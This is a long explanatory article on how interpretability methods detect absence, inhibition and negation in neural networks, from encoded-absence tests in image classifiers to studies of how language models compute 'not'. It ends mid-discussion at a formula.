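# How interpretability methods represent absence, negation and inhibited concepts in neural networks

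## What does it mean for a concept to be absent inside a neural network?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers design how a network learns, but nobody writes down what it learns, so researchers have to work that out afterwards from the numbers the network computes. Their most common methods list the concepts active in the network at a given moment, such as a place name or a request for something harmful.

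That kind of inventory doesn't list what is missing, and the missing item is sometimes the one that matters for AI safety. For example, a model may fail to refuse a dangerous request or leave a relevant fact out of its answer. "Absence" can refer to at least five different states of a network, and a method that detects one can miss the others.

### Activations and directions

Most current research concerns transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position, called the activation. Attention heads move information between positions, so the activation at "Jordan" can include the fact that the previous word was "Michael". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the activation at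 each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of component as reading from a shared stream and adding their results to it. An activation is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier components have written. A later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative.

Each neuron in an MLP multiplies its inputs by weights, which may be positive or negative, adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function. In the original transformer, this function is the ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

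Single neurons make poor units of meaning, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, lines through the space of possible activations along which some concept varies. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation $h$ is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The projection $\phi^\top h$ is a single number that measures how far the activation $h$ lies along the direction $\phi$, and its sign shows whether $h$ points along $\phi$ or against it. A feature is a concept that the network itself represents, usually as a direction. The hypothesis that features are directions is an approximation. Barez and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence for it, along with counterexamples in which a concept occupies a curved surface or several interacting subspaces.

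### Probes, steering and dictionaries

If researchers already have a concept in mind, a cheap way to find its direction is to collect contrastive pairs, inputs alike except for one property, and subtract the average activation on one side from the average on the other. For refusal, this difference of means is

$$r = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{model refuses}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{model complies})$$

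Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding $r$ pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model towards complying. Because $r$ is the difference of two averages, it gives a direction but no zero point, so calling refusal "absent" on some input requires a baseline.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component, or the part of an activation along one direction, to see what changes. A behaviour that disappears depended on what was removed or neutralised, but one that survives proves little, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

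A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be in a form too complicated for the probe. Barez and colleagues therefore list "the property is not encoded" among the conclusions not to draw from a failed probe.

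Probes and differences of means both require someone to choose the concept beforehand. A dictionary does not: it is a learned set of directions that rewrites any activation as a sum of a few of them. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, has two parts. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of numbers $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

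$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_d$$

Each entry $f_i$ belongs to one unit of the dictionary, called a latent, and $d_i$ is that latent's direction. Training adjusts the weights $W$, the offsets $b$ and $b_d$, and the directions so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$ while only a few of the $f_i$ are nonzero on any one input. A dictionary usually has several times as many latents as the activation has numbers. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. They hope that each latent matches one of the network's own features, but training does not guarantee this. A transcoder uses the same two equations but reads the input of an MLP and reproduces the MLP's output, so its latents describe a step of computation, whereas an autoencoder's latents describe a state.

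In the standard designs, the function $\sigma$ also turns negative values into zero, so these dictionaries are positive-only. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) removes that restriction to produce a signed dictionary, whose latents can be positive, zero or negative. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of $\sigma$ determines which concepts a dictionary can pick out at all, so a latent that stays at zero is weak evidence that the concept is missing from the network.

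### Five things that go by the name of absence

One pair of questions can illustrate all five. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million latents (which they call "features") across all the layers. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, requesting a one-word answer. The model apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

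**The concept is not represented.** For Jordan, the tracing found a group of latents specific to him. For Batkin, it found only responses to the separate pieces of the name and a general latent for first names. As far as anyone can tell, nothing in the network represents the sport Batkin plays, and if so, no method could read it off. In a milder and far more common form of absence, the network has a feature for the concept but the input doesn't activate it, as with chess in the question about Jordan.

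**The activation lies at the opposite pole.** Some concepts have two ends, like hot and cold. Zhu and colleagues compared sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman" and found a latent in their signed dictionary that was positive for one and negative for the other. The name "Michael" would presumably fall well to the male side of such an axis, although they did not report a test on names. "Woman" would then be absent from "Michael" in a stronger sense than from "basketball", which should fall near the middle.

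**A unit is active when something is missing.** In the Batkin question, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of active "unknown name" latents. These seem to come on by default whenever a name appears, unless the model has information about the person named. The lack of information therefore has its own positive value, and a positive-only dictionary will list it like any other concept. Labelling these latents is still difficult, because someone inspecting the example texts sees many names and has to notice how they differ from famous ones.

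**The concept would have been active, but something inhibited it.** Inhibition means that one part of a network lowers the activation of another, possibly to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "can't answer" latents that lead to apologies like the one about Batkin. Latents that respond to user dialogue in general activate them, so the model declines by default. On the Jordan question, "known answer" and "known entity" latents inhibit the "can't answer" latents, leaving them weakly active or inactive.

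Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening on the model. When they activated the "known answer" latents on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the same latents on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". The mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" latents were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Inhibiting them strongly enough restored the apology, so their activity had been suppressing the model's admission of ignorance. The account is still incomplete, because the interventions had to be strong compared with the latents' ordinary values, and activating the "unknown name" latents was not enough to make the model decline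 the Jordan question.

**The concept is active inside but missing from the output.** While the model was writing its apology about Batkin, latents related to sport were also active and promoted the name of a sport as the next word. The "can't answer" pathway had a stronger effect, so the apology named no sport. Such omissions are often not suspicious. For example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin" and doesn't mention Texas, although "Texas" latents led to that answer. This situation suits existing tools best of the five because the concept appears in the inventory, but someone still has to compare the inventory with the answer and decide which of the many omissions matter.

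### Encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, supply a formal definition, which they developed for image classifiers and tested there. Let $z$ be the activation of a unit, let $s$ be the rest of the input, and let $C$ be 1 if some concept is present in the input and 0 if it is not. The unit encodes the absence of the concept, in the context $s$, if

$$z(s, C=1) < z(s, C=0)$$

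Under this definition, adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. A concept here is any family of input patterns that have the same effect on the unit, whether or not people have a name for it. The definition also applies to directions, with the projection onto the direction in place of the unit's activation.

A unit can be active when a concept is absent if it has a positive input and a negative weight from whatever represents the concept. Suppose the unit computes $z = \max(0,\ p - 2c)$, where $p$ is the positive input and $c$ is the concept's activation. With $p = 1$ and the concept absent ($c = 0$), the unit outputs 1. With the concept present ($c = 1$), $p - 2c$ is −1, so the unit outputs 0. The positive input can come from a constant offset, an average over the previous layer or another concept. If it comes from another concept, the unit represents "this and not that".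 The "can't answer" latents fit this last pattern, since user dialogue activates them and a known answer inhibits them.

The same arithmetic makes absences easy to confuse, because the unit also outputs 0 when there is no drive ($p = 0$) and no concept. Hesse and colleagues point out that after a ReLU, an inhibited unit looks exactly like one that nothing activated. Telling them apart requires comparing two inputs or looking at the total before the ReLU. Comparing two inputs seldom isolates a single change, because removing an object from a photograph means putting something else in its place, and changing "Jordan" to "Batkin" alters more than how well known the name is.

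The definition covers two of the five situations directly: the unit that fires to signal a lack, and the concept that something inhibits. Both come from the same wiring on different inputs. The "can't answer" latents encode the absence of a known answer, so they fire on the Batkin question, where that answer is missing, and the known answer to the Jordan question inhibits them. The version of the definition for directions also covers the opposite pole, because adding "woman" to an input lowers its projection onto an axis with "man" at the positive end. It therefore does not distinguish an opposite from a lack. The definition excludes a concept that the network does not represent, since adding the concept would lower nothing. It also excludes a concept that is active inside the network but missing from the output, because that situation concerns how the activations relate to the text.

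When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, either something inhibited the refusal or nothing in the network marked the request as harmful, and the refusal latents may read close to zero in both cases. If training weakens a model's disposition to be honest, the honesty direction may still exist but with smaller projections onto it, and detecting that change requires comparing the trained model with an earlier version. If a model leaves a fact out of its answer, its activations can reveal the omission only if the fact was active in the network, and the text alone doesn't show whether it was.

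## Do image classifiers use the absence of things in a picture?

Image classifiers do use absence, at least some of the time. Hesse and colleagues, who formally defined encoded absence, found patterns that suppress most of the units they tested in three well-known image classifiers. Another classifier, trained on photographs of skin, treated the absence of a patch of colour as evidence of cancer. It is less clear how much suppression affects final predictions, because the only test that isolates it found a fairly small effect.

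### A network that detects a missing green pixel

Their simplest trained example is a tiny network that sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. Each image is a black square, 32 pixels on a side, with 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue and purple. Half of the images also have one green pixel. The network has two layers and two outputs, "green" and "no green". After training, one channel of the first layer responded to green and the other to red and blue. (A channel is a single detector that an image network applies at every position.)

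Let $g$ be the total green signal in the image and $r$ the total red and blue signal. With round numbers in place of the trained weights, and leaving out the averaging over positions, the outputs are

$$y_{\text{green}} = 15g - r$$

$$y_{\text{no green}} = r - 15g$$

If every coloured pixel contributes 1, an image with ten red and blue pixels and no green one gives a "no green" output of 10. Adding a green pixel lowers the output to −5. Here $g$ inhibits the output and $r$ raises it. In the real network, this output averaged 0.22 on images without green and −0.11 after Hesse and colleagues added a green pixel to each.

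The network has no constant offsets, so only the red and blue pixels can activate the "no green" output. A black image would score 0 on "no green", even though it contains no green. The output responds to images that have coloured pixels but no green ones. Because the weights are mirrored, red and blue pixels also suppress the "green" output, although they carry no information about the right answer, so a unit can encode an absence that is useless for the task.

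### Why the usual explanations miss it

Attribution methods divide a unit's activation among the parts of the input. The version in these experiments, Integrated Gradients, brightens the image gradually from black and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. For a unit $f$ and a pixel value $x_i$, the attribution is

$$A_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Because of the factor $x_i$, a value of zero always receives an attribution of zero. In an image without green, all the green values are zero, so the whole "no green" score goes to the red and blue pixels. The attribution map therefore makes the output look like a detector of red and blue.

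Feature visualisation leads to the same mistake. It searches for the input that activates a unit most, and for a unit that detects "no green", that input is full of red and blue. Green is missing from the picture, but so are things the unit ignores, so the picture doesn't show that the absence of green matters.

Some less common methods come closer to showing how a network uses absence. One kind of counterfactual explanation swaps pieces between two images until the prediction changes. It correctly identifies the green pixel, but it doesn't show whether the pixel raised the "green" output, lowered the "no green" output or did both. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) explain a neuron over its whole range of activation, not just its highest activations. In networks with a ReLU, however, they use the values after the ReLU, which no longer show inhibition.

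### Attribution on other classes, and visualisation by minimisation

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to the standard tools. The first, non-target attribution, computes the attribution for one class on images from other classes. In the example above, it measures how each pixel affects the "no green" output in an image that contains green. Each red or blue pixel gets +1 and the green pixel gets −15, which shows that green inhibits the output.

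The second change is to search for the input that minimises the unit's activation, measured as the total before the ReLU. For "no green", the result is a green pixel. With real photographs, the search slid a window across the images and kept the patches with the lowest totals. Both changes also worked on a small hand-built model of a motion detector in the fly's visual system, whose output rises with rightward motion and falls with leftward motion. The standard tools showed only the rightward motion.

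Neither change required new algorithms, since earlier researchers had already minimised activations and computed attributions for the "wrong" class for other purposes. The main practical problem is the amount of computation, because a classifier with a thousand classes has far too many combinations of class and image. To reduce it, Hesse and colleagues computed non-target attributions only on the ten images that contained a channel's least activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178, against 112 for random images. The shortcut therefore finds some signal, but the high figure for random images shows that negative attributions are noisy, so a single one is weak evidence.

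### Pasting patches into photographs

Their main test used three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, made of layers of channels like those in the green-pixel example. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and treats each one as a token. For every channel or neuron in the last layer before the classification step, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each and measured the activation again. The averages were as follows.

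| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, adding a random patch to photographs that strongly excite a channel had little effect on the channel's activation, while adding the channel's least activating patches removed more than two thirds of the activation. Every channel has a lowest-scoring patch, but that alone doesn't imply that the patch would lower the activation in such photographs.

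The test also included an older form of negation from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which labels neurons with logical formulas that can contain AND, OR and NOT. Pasting in the concept that followed a NOT had about the same effect as pasting in a random patch (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19, on the channels that had such a label). In these formulas, NOT means that a neuron's active regions don't overlap with a concept, which is equally true of concepts that have no effect on the neuron.

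The evidence is much weaker for the vision transformer. The least activating patches lowered the average by 0.10, and random patches alone account for 0.04 of that. The measure also makes an effect easier to find. Pasted patches hardly changed the token that summarises the whole image, so Hesse and colleagues used the lowest value at any token instead, and a patch chosen for its low score will tend to lower that minimum. They still found a statistically significant effect in 615 of the 768 neurons, compared with all 512 channels of VGG19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50.

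The convolutional figures are averages of totals before the ReLU, and with a larger patch of 64 pixels the VGG19 average falls to −0.38. The ReLU would remove negative values before the next layer, so part of the measured drop may never reach the prediction.

A further experiment measured the effect on predictions. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the channel that contributed most to the answer and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the photograph's border. This changed the answer in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But a piece of a German shepherd pasted next to a Border Collie is also positive evidence for "German shepherd". When the researchers allowed only changes that raised no neuron's activation, the figures dropped to 8.2% and 3.5%. Only this remaining difference of about five percentage points can count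 as evidence of suppression, and it probably underestimates the total effect because the patches targeted only one channel.

The examples suggest that the absences help to separate similar classes. One ResNet-50 channel that matters for recognising Border Collies responds to parts of that breed and is suppressed by patches showing Leonbergers, another large dog breed. This would help when something hides the dog's snout, since the absence of Leonberger features still counts in favour of "Border Collie". However, the researchers illustrated the pattern with three channels, and for each one they hand-picked three of the eight patches that activated it least. For two of those channels, the full set of eight showed several different concepts.

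### Images that excite and inhibit at once

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argued against relying on the least activating images to study inhibition. A ReLU outputs zero whether its input is −10 or −1, so negative weights matter only when something else in the image would otherwise activate the unit. The researchers therefore looked for "maximally tense" images, which excite and inhibit the same feature at the same time.

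To find them, they multiplied each entry of the previous layer's activation $h$ by the feature's sensitivity to it, giving a list of contributions:

$$S = \nabla_h f \odot h$$

If $E^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions to a feature and $E^-$ is the total size of the negative ones, the feature's value is roughly $E^+ - E^-$. This value can be near zero because both terms are small or because both are large and nearly cancel. For a curve-detecting unit in InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, some tense images, where both terms are large, contained a curve at the preferred angle in one place and a curve at an opposing angle in another. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, which made the images harder to interpret.

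The patch test partly answers this objection, because pasting a suppressing patch into a photograph that excites the channel produces something close to a tense image. A second objection is harder to answer. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 people six images that strongly activated a feature and asked them to pick, from nine new images, the one that activated it most and the one that inhibited it most. People were good at picking the exciting image at every depth of the network. They were much worse at picking the inhibiting image in the middle and late layers than in the first layer, where it was roughly the exciting pattern with the colours reversed. This seems to conflict with the Border Collie example, which comes from a late layer. Both results can be true, since a relation between two breeds may be easy to see afterwards but hard to predict, and the studies used different networks.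 Still, a count across many channels that were not selected by hand would be more convincing than three examples.

Hamblin and colleagues also identified another reason for inhibition. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so one feature slightly excites units unrelated to it, and negative weights can cancel this interference. In a toy network that computed the absolute values of six independent inputs, twelve hidden units were enough to keep the inputs separate. With fewer units, inputs began to excite and inhibit unrelated outputs. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images produced large positive and negative contributions for many features at once, as expected from such interference.

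Nearly every ResNet-50 channel has patterns that suppress it. All of those channels meet the definition of encoded absence, which requires only that a concept lower the activation. The patch test cannot show whether the suppression in a given channel helps rule out a similar class or reduces interference, and some channels may do the first while others do the second.

### A skin-lesion classifier that used a missing patch

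In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, some of the benign lesions have a colourful patch next to them. This is a known flaw, because a classifier can learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues built an extreme version of the dataset in which every benign training image had an artificial patch and no malignant one did.

A common remedy is to penalise the classifier during training for any attribution that falls on the patch. If $a_{\text{benign}}$ is the average size of the attribution inside the patch for the "benign" output, training minimises

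$$\text{error} + 2\lambda\, a_{\text{benign}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This stops the patch from raising "benign", but the patch can still lower "malignant". The researchers' version adds the non-target attribution:

$$\text{error} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{benign}} + a_{\text{malignant}})$$

They then tested the classifiers on images with the patches in different places. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

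| Penalty during training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Benign output only | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Both outputs | 89% | 81% | 59% |

With the usual penalty, the classifier recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one. It had largely stopped using the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of a malignant one. Someone checking its explanation for a malignant lesion would have found nothing wrong, because the photograph contained no patch to highlight.

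Penalising both outputs raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 17% to 43%. Some bias seems to remain, because adding a patch still makes the classifier miss about half of the malignant lesions it would otherwise have caught. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the penalty removes the bias, since accuracy on images without patches matches the 81% of a classifier trained on unbiased data. The improvement depends on the setting. When only half of the training images carried the bias, accuracy on malignant lesions with patches rose from 46% to 64%, but for a vision transformer it rose only from 56% to 60%.

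### Explaining a decision by what is missing

Older work studies how absence affects a classifier's decision, without examining the classifier's internal units. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the term "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, flu is more likely, and those two missing symptoms are the pertinent negatives.

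Their method searches for the smallest addition to an input that changes the classifier's predicted class. It cannot remove anything, and an optional term keeps the result looking like a realistic image. Given a handwritten 3, it finds a short horizontal line near the top that would turn the prediction into a 5. The missing line is called a pertinent negative, and its absence is part of the explanation for "3". The method also works on data other than images. In a test with a classifier that rated the fraud risk of invoices, experts reviewed the method's explanations for 45 cases and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives.

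"Adding" is easy to define for white digits on black, where a black pixel is empty, but a colour photograph has no such empty value. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, redefined adding as increasing the score of some recognisable concept, such as "bangs" or "heavy makeup", without lowering the others. For one skin lesion classified as melanoma, their method's explanation was that the lesion was not rounder. The classifier would have called a rounder one a mole. In a study with 200 people, participants preferred pertinent negatives to the other explanations. The method penalises removing things but does not forbid it, and one of the published examples removes a woman's bangs.

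A pertinent negative doesn't show that anything inside the network encodes an absence. The extra line may change the classification from 3 to 5 just by raising the score for 5, without affecting any unit that supports 3. The 84% figure for pasted patches has the same ambiguity, and resolving it requires a measurement inside the network.

### Vision transformers, mixed units and other activation functions

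Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that vision transformers use absence in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They trained a positive-only dictionary with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, one of the three latents most important for classification was what they call an "Elsewhere" latent. In a photograph of a rabbit, such a latent is active across much of the image but not on the rabbit, and it becomes inactive everywhere if the researchers remove the rabbit. It seems to represent "the rabbit is in this picture, but not here". A heatmap of the latent would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background. Because the latent represents absence at particular positions rather than from the whole image, and the evidence is mostly examples, the study supports the patch test but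 doesn't confirm its numbers.

These experiments all use images, apart from the invoices and some brain scans in the 2018 study. Hesse and colleagues suggest that non-target attribution could reveal inhibition in language models, but they did not test this. They also treat each channel as representing one concept, although many channels respond to several. They argue that the additional concepts make a channel's description longer but not wrong, and that the method would work equally well on directions. Applying it to directions would first require finding the right ones.

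The method also depends on the activation function. With a ReLU, a high value means that a unit is active, and a negative total means that something inhibited it. Functions such as tanh let negative values through, so a network could equally use negative values for a concept's presence and positive values for its absence. Minimisation would then show the concept and maximisation its absence, but a researcher could not tell from the pictures which case applies. Smoother versions of the ReLU, common in language models, also let some negative values through. Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found that a small group of neurons in such models uses negative totals to process grammar, so a negative total in these models can carry information.

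## How do language models compute "not"?

Two detailed studies from 2026 found that language models process "not" by both lowering the scores of answers that the negation rules out and raising the scores of alternatives, such as "solid" for "not a gas". The studies reached different conclusions about which process contributes more and why models still get so many negated questions wrong. Both examined the internals of fairly small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

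### Suppression and construction

A language model can often recall a fact by adding up separate clues. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute independently to the answer "Italy". But "not" can apply to any concept and favours no answer by itself, so it has to combine with another word before it can help pick one.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, set out two hypotheses about how models process "not" in prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians, without ever representing "not an amphibian" as such. Under the construction hypothesis, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation of "not an amphibian", which favours mammals and other alternatives.

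Earlier interpretability work found attention heads that lower the scores of the tokens they attend to, which suggests that language models compute "not" by suppression, though some neuroscience research suggests that people do it by construction.

### Scores that move the right way but not far enough

Zhou and colleagues made 648 pairs of prompts by putting each of 162 questions into four templates. One prompt in each pair is affirmative ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a") and the other contains a negation. Each has its own correct answer, such as "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one.

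A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The researchers compared the two answers by subtraction:

$$D = \text{logit}(\text{dog}) - \text{logit}(\text{frog})$$

The model gets the negated prompt right if $D$ is above zero there. Under a second measure, sensitivity, $D$ only has to be higher on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one. Suppose $D$ is −6 on the affirmative prompt and −1 on the negated prompt. "Not" has moved the scores five points towards "dog", but "frog" still has the higher score.

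This was common. The table gives percentages for six base models, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

| Model | Affirmative prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Scores shift the right way | Negated prompts correct without late attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
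| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Guessing between two answers would give accuracy near 50%, but it would not shift the scores the right way in over 95% of pairs. Saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in training also provide evidence against guessing. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training and later partly recovered, so early on it was systematically choosing the wrong answer. Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, however, because a tiny shift counts as much as a large one.

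The last column shows the effect of disabling attention in the later layers. The researchers chose a layer and, from there onwards, let the final position of the prompt attend only to itself and to the first token, a marker without content, so that it received no more information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, and accuracy on affirmative prompts was almost normal when the restriction began at the layer that worked best. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late attention heads act as a shortcut, promoting words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" comes before it.

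The gains are somewhat inflated, because they were measured on the same prompts used to pick each model's best layer. Even with these gains, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the late shortcut doesn't explain all the errors.

### From "not gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues then traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B compute the part of negation they get right. They first examined activations at the last token of the concept that follows "not". By layer 4, a linear probe could detect almost perfectly from these activations whether the prompt contained a negation. Early attention heads must therefore copy information about "not" to the concept's position.

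In Llama, attention heads around layer 14 pass the result to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. Disabling attention in those layers sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy because the shortcut is there.

To find out what the middle layers pass on, the researchers used LogitLens, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that normally turns the model's last activation into logits. This shows which words' logits the component raises or lowers. When the negated concept was "gas", the attention outputs raised "solid". They raised "America" for "in Asia" and "inland" for "located near the ocean".

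Another language model then checked the ten most strongly raised words in each layer from 10 to 18. For more than 80% of the prompts, it found at least one word related to the negated phrase. For just over 30%, it found words related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "Europe", among the most strongly lowered words. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that models use both mechanisms and that construction matters more.

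The gap between 80% and 30% is less decisive than it looks. Far more words fit "not in Europe" than fit "Europe", so matches are easier to find for construction. The checking model's instructions ruled out weak connections, but one of their worked examples counts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". LogitLens also detects suppression only when a component actively lowers the logits of the concept's words. It misses cases where an attention head just stops passing the concept along, even though those words lose support.

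### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

The other study focuses on this kind of reduced passing-along. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions from six benchmarks covering facts, reasoning and images. They negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model had answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?"

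The share of repeated answers across the eight models ranged from 37% for Gemma 3-27B to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Two commercial models, neither of them its developer's strongest, did better than most of the open ones but still failed often. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 40%. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

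Some of the repetition may be due to the questions. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is grammatical but strange, and a sensible reader might assume that the "not" was a slip. Yoon and colleagues deliberately kept unnatural questions like this when they validated their set. However, that assumption would not easily explain another pattern in the errors. Each model gave certain answers to negated questions especially often, and in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark, it failed more often when one of these was the answer it should have avoided.

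The researchers analyzed the internals of four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, using only cases in which the model had successfully changed its answer. Information about "not" reached the final position mostly through other words, especially those naming the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". The direct route from "not" to the final position had almost no effect.

They then computed a direction for negation as the difference between the mean final-position activations for the negated and plain questions. At layer 22, the differences for individual pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to that mean difference, where 1 would mean that they all point the same way. So the change is similar whether the question is about the capital of Spain or the colour of a shirt, and most of it cannot be information about the new answer. It seems to be a general signal that later layers turn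 into a specific answer.

Subtracting this negation direction from the activation on a negated question restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The highest rate was in Gemma 3-12B, and the effect was much weaker outside the Gemma family. The next table gives the share of answers that matched the original, with the direction removed at one fixed layer per model. A few answers matched even without the intervention, so the difference between the columns measures its effect.

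| Model | No intervention | Negation direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |

The layer used for Llama was a poor choice, because the largest effect came much earlier in the network. But even with a better layer, in a follow-up on factual questions, removing the shared direction restored only 21% of Llama's original answers, compared with 57% for Gemma 3-12B. A single shared direction therefore describes negation well in Gemma, but at best partially in the other models.

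### How "Madrid" gives way to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues describe three changes that follow the negation signal. Some attention heads attend less to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". In one head in layer 31, the share of attention on those words fell from 36% to 9%. Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and promote city names in general. Certain MLP neurons promote a particular city, such as Paris, and that city stays much the same whichever answer the question rules out.

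The researchers tested these components by resetting them on negated questions to the values they had on the plain questions. Resetting five attention heads brought back the original answer in 37% of cases, resetting 256 neurons did so in 44%, and resetting both did so in 56%. Resetting randomly chosen components changed the scores far less.

The details fit the three-part description less neatly. Restoring what the layer-31 head passes on from the answer words closed less than 1% of the gap between the two answers, so weaker retrieval by that head alone matters little. The neurons that supposedly promote the alternative, "Paris", help make it more probable than the original answer, "Madrid", largely by suppressing "Madrid". When the researchers reset these neurons, the original answer typically became almost 60 times more probable and the alternative about 12 times less probable. When they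 instead doubled the neurons' response to negation, the original answer became nearly 4,000 times less probable, but the alternative also became about three times less probable.

The same changes were smaller in the failures. Attention from the layer-31 head to the answer words fell only to 17%. Doubling the neurons' response changed 41% of the repeated answers.

Yoon and colleagues also used this diagnosis to train Gemma 3-12B. Their method multiplies the shift that negation already causes in the model's logits until an alternative answer scores highest, with a larger margin for questions where the model was more confident of its original answer. The model then learns to produce the enlarged shift by itself. The share of cases in which it changed its answer rose from 58% to 97% on held-out questions from the benchmark used in training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. Nearly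 all of the new answers were still of the right kind.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both studies found that "not" first affects the representations of nearby words, and that its effect reaches the final position in the middle layers. Both also found that the correction is present even when the model's answer is wrong.

They explain the failures differently. Zhou and colleagues blame a competing shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues say that the correction itself is too weak. Much of this disagreement disappears when it is written as a sum:

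$$D_{\text{negated}} = D_{\text{plain}} + \text{shift}$$

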